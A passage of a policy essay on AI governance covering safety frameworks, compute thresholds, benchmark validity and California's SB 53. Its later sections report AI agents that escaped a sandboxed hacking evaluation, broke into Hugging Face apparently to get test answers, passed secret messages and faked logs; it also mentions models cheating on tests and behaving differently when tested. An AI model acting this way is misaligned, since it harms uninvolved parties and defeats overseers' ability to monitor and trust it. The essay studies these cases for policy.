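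Scorecards may still influence what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was affecting companies' internal discussions, and noted that five of the nine had answered its survey. He has an interest in believing this, and answering a survey does not itself make a company safer. Stronger evidence would be if a company that scored zero for internal audit then adopted it, and its auditors found and fixed a fault.

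### The case for frameworks that can change

Many of these criticisms assume that a framework is a promise to the public. Stelling and colleagues write that a framework can also help a company learn to manage risks that nobody has managed before. A company that is still learning should expect to revise its rules, and it will write less ambitious ones if it thinks they are permanent.

Anthropic's experience supports this view. In its post about version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers because it needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. If that account is right, a voluntary document improved an actual safeguard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies later built their own classifiers against biological weapons.

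Rigid rules can also make safety work worse. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a full round of testing every three months. Teams tested often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods, so the company extended the interval to six months. The longer interval probably led to better tests, even though the requirement looks weaker in the text. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and revising the rule was the right response.

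The need to learn does not excuse every revision. It doesn't explain why xAI replaced "would" with "may", or why Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils that make its safety decisions. It is also a weaker defence in places such as California, where the state can fine a company for violating its own framework, because vague wording then protects the company as well as giving it room to learn. Anthropic changed its testing schedule after finding from experience that the old one made the tests worse, but it had no such experience with pausing when it gave up its promise to pause alone.

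## Compute and benchmark thresholds

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use *training compute* as a proxy when deciding which AI companies have legal duties. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). A company that writes its own safety framework can decide which of its models to test, but lawmakers have to tell every company whether it has duties, preferably before anyone has built a dangerous model. They chose training compute because it can be calculated in advance, before there is a model to test.

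The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order.

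### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the parameters are the numbers the model learns) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The usual estimate is therefore six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the sum is:

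6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. The model's developer would have extra duties in the EU, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

Outsiders can check the total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the example model would occupy about 19,000 chips for ten weeks. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many are used and for how long without looking at the developer's data or designs. Heim and Koessler also estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26, so either threshold exempts students and most small start-ups.

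### How a fixed number ages

Researchers keep finding better training data and methods, so developers need fewer operations each year to give a model the same abilities. If the requirement falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. California's threshold would then miss new models with that ability, and the European threshold would only just include them.

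Until recently, a common estimate of LLM algorithmic progress was threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that range from about threefold to fourfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate includes improvements made after the main training run.

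| Yearly fall in the operations needed | What a 10^26 ability takes after two years | Which thresholds it exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | The EU's |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | The EU's, barely |
| 10× | 10^24 | Neither |
| 50× | 4 × 10^22 | Neither |

The interval is wide because few developers publish their training compute, and because benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend. Estimates also depend on the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and estimates that the compute needed falls 60-fold a year. At the other extreme, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of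 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together, that is a factor of about 44 over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But their experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of the European threshold, and some known improvements save more compute in larger training runs.

Progress may also have sped up since Ho's estimate. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so this finding doesn't translate directly into a rate for the table. But even the slowest rate in the table would cut the operations needed by three-quarters in two years.

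Meanwhile, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore become too low, because it covers more and more models that are ordinary for their year, and at the same time too high to cover smaller models that gain the abilities that worried the legislators. Heim and Koessler accept that it is not obvious whether regulators should raise or lower it.

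### A first filter

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls compute thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Heim and Koessler make much the same case at length. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to come with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. None of these relationships is exact, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that it should only be used to select models for closer review by officials, and that tests of a model's abilities should then determine which safeguards it needs.

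Regulators in other fields also use crude filters to decide what gets closer scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level, and investigates further only if it is. The EU's rules for very large online platforms apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users.

Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts the number of operations usually gets a worse model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since a developer could train a model to fail a particular test while keeping its other abilities.

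Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. No model in use at the time had reached 10^26, so the American threshold applied to nothing, while existing models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data. Small models were also overtaking large ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. (This comparison exaggerates the difference in compute, because a developer can train a small model on much more text.)

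Hooker also warns that a vague definition of training invites Goodhart's law. The AI Act's recitals count everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute and companies repeat it constantly. But they cite estimates that improvements after the main run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. With such improvements, the example model could perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 to 7.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold.

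Hooker would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep up with progress, but it would cover the same share of models whether all of them were dangerous or none were. Developers would also find it harder to predict whether a planned model would be covered. At the time, Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models and so had a stake in the rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, drew on the essay.

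Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for. The two papers agree that compute is a poor measure of danger. A threshold can still be a useful filter if it flags many harmless models, because later tests will clear them. The more serious problem would be many dangerous models falling below the threshold, where the law would not require anyone to test them. The dispute therefore depends on how often developers can build dangerous models with too little compute to reach the threshold. Doing so has become easier since 2024.

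### Strong models below the threshold

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took about 3% of the computing power to train. At the same ratio, the student of a teacher trained with 10^26 operations would need 3 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models. The teacher would still be above the threshold, but the student could belong to a different company in a different country.

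Developers can also use computing power when someone runs the model. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites results in which performance kept rising as the computing power per problem grew 10,000-fold. A model below the threshold might therefore match one above it if its user pays for enough computing power. There are limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year.

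This is awkward for a law because a developer can't know during training how much computing power a customer will later use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some systems, but says that no simple fix is likely to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Retraining a downloaded model to help with attacks would therefore add little to the total.

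OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5 because it put more of its effort into the later stages of training, according to a September 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though larger initial runs still help. Training compute still gives some indication of a model's abilities, but a low figure is much weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2023.

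### How the laws deal with this

From the start, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission change the threshold as technology improves and classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the second power could apply to a model whose developer used distillation to stay below the threshold, because the Act also lets officials rely on "indicators and benchmarks."

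In the United States, the federal threshold ended when President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. California and New York later wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into their own laws and reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test keeps those duties on the largest companies even as training gets cheaper, but it also spares a small company with a dangerous model. None of these laws uses Hooker's percentile or counts the computing power that customers use.

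A compute threshold does not by itself change how a hazard leads to harm. Its effect depends on the duties attached to it. In the EU, these include testing the model and reducing its risks, so the threshold does not replace an examination of the system. Drift would occur if officials began to treat models below the threshold as safe. To avoid this, they need another way to find dangerous models, and the AI Act relies largely on benchmarks for this.

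### What a benchmark score measures

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a score. Suppose an official wants to know whether a chatbot could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and gives it 200 multiple-choice questions about virology. The chatbot could score 90% because it has memorised textbooks, yet be no help to an amateur whose cell cultures keep dying. *Construct validity* is how well a test score supports a claim about the ability of interest, which here is giving practical help in a laboratory.

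*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard checks of construct validity. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different abilities don't track each other too closely to be told apart. If the chatbot's virology score always matched its French grammar score, the virology test would probably be measuring general ability.

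Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They searched 46,114 papers for keywords, narrowed the results with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts answer a set of questions about each remaining benchmark. Almost all of the papers had a weakness in at least one area:

- About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment often tested disputed qualities such as "harmlessness".
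- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27% included material chosen because it was easy to obtain.
- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- About 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

A benchmark built from convenient material can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Leaving out estimates of chance variation matters most when scores are used as thresholds. On a test with 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by four points, so an 80% threshold might put two equally dangerous models on opposite sides.

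The percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately. The sample also consists of published academic benchmarks, whereas developers often use private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Those tests may be better, but outsiders are less able to check. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found shortcomings there too. They recommend stating what a test can't measure and estimating probabilities of harm.

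### Safety scores that track general ability

In *Safetywashing*, an influential study of discriminant validity, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are safer or just more capable.

Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with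 each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another test of general ability.

| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
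| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

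Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could raise its score on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on a version of a bias test as a safety measure, although the scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The test's creators had presented that version as a comparison for the real test.

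Small differences in design can determine which group a test belongs to. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards a model for getting more answers right, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. A measure that isolates the calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

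A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, whatever the cause. Problems arise when someone treats the score as a measure of overall safety. Almost any larger model would have satisfied a regulator who demanded higher TruthfulQA scores, and that model would usually have known more about biological weapons too. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate poorly with capability.

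The study also offers some support for compute thresholds. The biosecurity score had a correlation of −91.1% with training compute, so among the 2024 chat models, those trained with more compute tended to have more dangerous knowledge. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to 70 billion and more, which makes a strong overall trend easier to find. The correlation doesn't establish whether 10^25 operations is a sensible threshold, and most of the sample predates the reasoning models that get their abilities in other ways.

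### When every model passes

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right. For example, a framework might require stronger safeguards once a model scores 80% on a virology test. If every new model scores 98%, the test can't distinguish models that can only just guide an amateur through a virology experiment from models well past that point.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed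 how long a person would need for them. Cotra wrote that "it's really hard to discriminate between different capability levels". If a threshold had been set at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but models catch up with those too. According to Cotra, horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, a set of tasks eight times as long would stay useful for just over 18 months longer. Someone also has to find experts to spend days on each task to measure how long it takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models in November, and according to its full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

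*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Long horizons on a benchmark may also be a poor measure of performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real tasks inside their companies. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Those figures were extrapolated from a different index, so the extrapolation may explain some of the gap.

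Models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested, much as some cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Bengio and colleagues concluded that it has become harder to test models reliably before release, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected.

### Deciding without a score

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. These companies treated an inconclusive result as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule is cautious, but it depends on how much evidence a company wants before it considers a danger ruled out, and a company in a hurry could settle for less.

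Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research looks more precise. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets two conditions. First, AI abilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup must plausibly be due to AI doing the research rather than something else, such as more computing power.

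Applying these conditions takes a lot of judgment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's outside assessment, which found that abilities were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The interval was roughly 1.3 to 3, with the threshold of two in the middle. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and days later it still judged, in its system card for Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met it.

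Other outsiders can't settle the disagreement because they haven't seen most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety concern. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the argument.

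In one respect this is the opposite of drift, because evaluators have moved from reading a score to examining how a company works, which brings them closer to the mechanisms of risk. This examination is also much harder to administer. An official can fine a company for failing to report a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but would struggle to prove that a company misjudged the causes of its own progress.

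### A proposal to use loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

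Loss tracks a model's abilities more closely than compute does because it also reflects better data and methods, so a threshold based on loss would not become outdated in the way 10^26 does. But developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss also leaves out the computing power used when people run the model. It would be harder to verify than compute, because a cloud company can count chips, but OpenAI measured its loss on a private sample of its own code, so an outsider could not repeat the measurement without OpenAI's help.

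The milestone is the more unusual part of the proposal. The EU and Californian laws impose duties on a developer that exceeds the compute threshold but let it continue training. Pachocki's proposal would make it stop until it could monitor its models well enough, and so would directly require a safeguard. Enforcing this would require a reliable test of how well a company can monitor its models.

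## California's frontier AI law and an incident it did not cover

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has imposed legal duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills to address the same dangers, so comparing their texts is a good way to test for cutback at adoption, in which a duty to act becomes a duty to publish.

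### What changed between the bills

The main differences are clear from the texts in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models | No release or commercial use if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Describe how the company reviews risks before release or extensive internal use |
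| Safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Describe the company's approach to safeguards |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut models down promptly | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Describe how the company uses outside evaluators |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish it | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Tests | Keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Publish a summary of risk assessments and their results |
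| Incidents | Report within 72 hours, even if nobody was harmed | Report within 15 days, in most cases only if someone was harmed |
| Cloud companies | Identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

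SB 53 drops most of the duties to act and turns several into duties to describe. A large developer's published plan must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, outside evaluation and the security of model weights, but the law sets no standard for any of them. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the final bill, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so in its plan.

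Some changes went the other way. SB 53 dropped one purely written duty, a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and added duties that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must submit summaries to the state of any assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish their reasons for any material change to their safety plan. SB 53 still requires them to act, because they must follow the plan, although they decide what it contains.

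Legislators removed the shutdown and audit requirements in stages. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In July 2025, an Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require only that developers disclose whether they could, which the California State Assembly's analysis described as "a disclosure requirement only". The enacted law omits that disclosure requirement too. Legislators first moved the start date for audits from 2026 to 2030. *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*, from San Francisco Public Press, described this version of the bill, which also had fines of up to $10 million. The final law has no audit requirement, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

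The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's yearly revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

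These cuts fit the charge of drift well. However, SB 1047 never took effect, so California did not lose an existing safeguard. SB 53 gave companies more obligations than they would have had with no frontier AI law.

### Why Newsom wanted a different bill

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Newsom's argument that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security". This is a reasonable objection to a compute threshold, since smaller models can be dangerous too, but it doesn't explain the differences between the bills. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. If Newsom's argument is right, SB 53 could also give the public a false sense of security, since it covers the same models with fewer safeguards.

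People also disagreed about whether the danger was real. Eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarises the group's near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 follows that list closely, although the California State Senate acknowledged in a press release that the group did not endorse any specific bill. There was therefore a policy argument for the narrower law, but Winshell (2025) also reported, in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, that lobbying by the technology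 industry had weakened the bill.

Immature science could explain why legislators delayed the audit requirement to 2030, since the delay was meant to leave time to write auditing standards. But it doesn't explain why they then removed the requirement, and Illinois has since required annual audits. It explains the loss of the shutdown requirement even less well. SB 1047's requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, and being able to turn off one's own servers is mostly an engineering problem. Even if some developers would have found that difficult, they could easily have disclosed whether they could do it. Politics better explains that cut. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign".

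### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had put the models in an isolated environment with no internet access. Without being told to, AI agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, apparently to get the answers to the test.

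Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Arnold and Llerena (2026) call the attack the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public.

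The incident included every step in the mechanism of risk. OpenAI had created a hazard by running models with strong hacking abilities and no filters. Its isolation and monitoring failed, and an uninvolved company was harmed and had to stop the attack itself. The damage was limited and nobody was injured, so it was unclear whether the law applied.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Under SB 53, a developer must report a *critical safety incident* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

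1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

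The loss-of-control category does not apply because nobody was hurt, even though it sounds like what happened. The categories for catastrophic harm and for injuries from stolen weights do not apply either, because neither kind of harm occurred. Only the deception category could cover the incident, and only if all of its conditions are met.

The first condition is deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Another reading is that the agents were just using every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which, according to Mission Local, found that the agents had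 left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by deception, so this condition now looks easier to meet.

The second condition concerns the purpose of the test. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the condition is arguably met because, as far as they know, nobody designing the test had considered an attack on a real company.

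Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to show. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is much less severe than one that kills 50 people or costs a billion dollars. They also note that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, so greater hacking ability alone can't be enough to meet the condition.

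The opposing argument is reasonable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, though on a much smaller scale than the definition requires. Someone who thought a billion-dollar autonomous attack very unlikely should probably consider it more likely after hundreds of agents escaped and attacked a company together. But the law does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, or how large an increase must be to count as material.

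At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report every time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. The evidence about faked logs came out after Snow spoke, but it affects only the deception condition, and the office might well have reached the same conclusion with it.

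According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws define a critical safety incident in the same terms as California's. A similar incident would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states.

### What a report would have contained

Even if SB 53 had applied, officials would not have learned much from the required report. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public would not have seen this one. More people learned about the incident from OpenAI's voluntary post than would have from a compulsory report. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports.

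The definition also requires a developer to know too much before it reports. It may take months of investigation to learn whether an agent deceived its developer or whether an incident shows increased risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of reporting is to produce this information, so the law should not require it before a report. A developer that is unsure can also decide by itself that an event doesn't qualify, and officials may never find out that there was anything to decide. New York City's hiring law has the same problem, because an empty website could mean compliance or a violation. Members of the public can report incidents too, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, but outsiders can only report incidents they know about.

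Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. They would also let an agency write detailed rules and investigate serious cases. Such requirements could overwhelm officials with minor reports. METR had found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, and a rule covering every such attempt could produce thousands of filings that nobody reads. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports and send quick notices only for the worst ones. That seems workable, especially since the current form is so short.

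The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes this approach further than SB 53 does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill's definition of a critical safety incident has four independent triggers, three of which don't require any harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in SB 1047.

### Would SB 1047 have helped?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. SB 1047 would have required a report of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own in a way no user requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The Hugging Face incident seems to fit both, and neither requires deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could still have argued that the incident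 did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, a condition much like the hardest one in SB 53.

It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its strongest provision banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was running an evaluation, so California would have had to show that it was not reasonable to test a hacking model without filters in an environment the model could escape.

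The shutdown requirement would not have helped much either, because a developer can't shut a system down in time if it doesn't know that anything is wrong. According to California's later complaint against OpenAI, the company said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Other requirements in SB 1047 would have applied from before training began, with no exemption for tests. Developers would have had to protect their models against misuse and take reasonable care to keep them from posing unreasonable risks. An outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked compliance every year and might have noticed weak monitoring. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that such audits could have been a first step toward preventing loss-of-control incidents. But the first audits were due during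 2026, so an auditor might not have examined OpenAI before July.

### What OpenAI let outsiders see

OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the incident but limited the scope. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, how far the security failures extended, or how well the company had investigated and fixed them. Within these limits, they could describe in some detail what the agents did.

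Those limits excluded several questions that Arnold and Llerena had listed in July, such as whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, whether it had secured the test environment adequately and how quickly it detected the breach. Calvin thought the investigators had done a good job but told Mission Local there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". An auditor with duties set by law would be better able to answer that question, because the company could not set the scope of the audit.

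More incidents became public over the summer. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's leaders had also opposed SB 1047. A stronger law would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so asking for one puts OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than promising to do more by itself. Still, it is hard to argue that a reporting duty is too burdensome when a leading company that would have to comply is asking for a stricter one.

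### The case for starting with evidence

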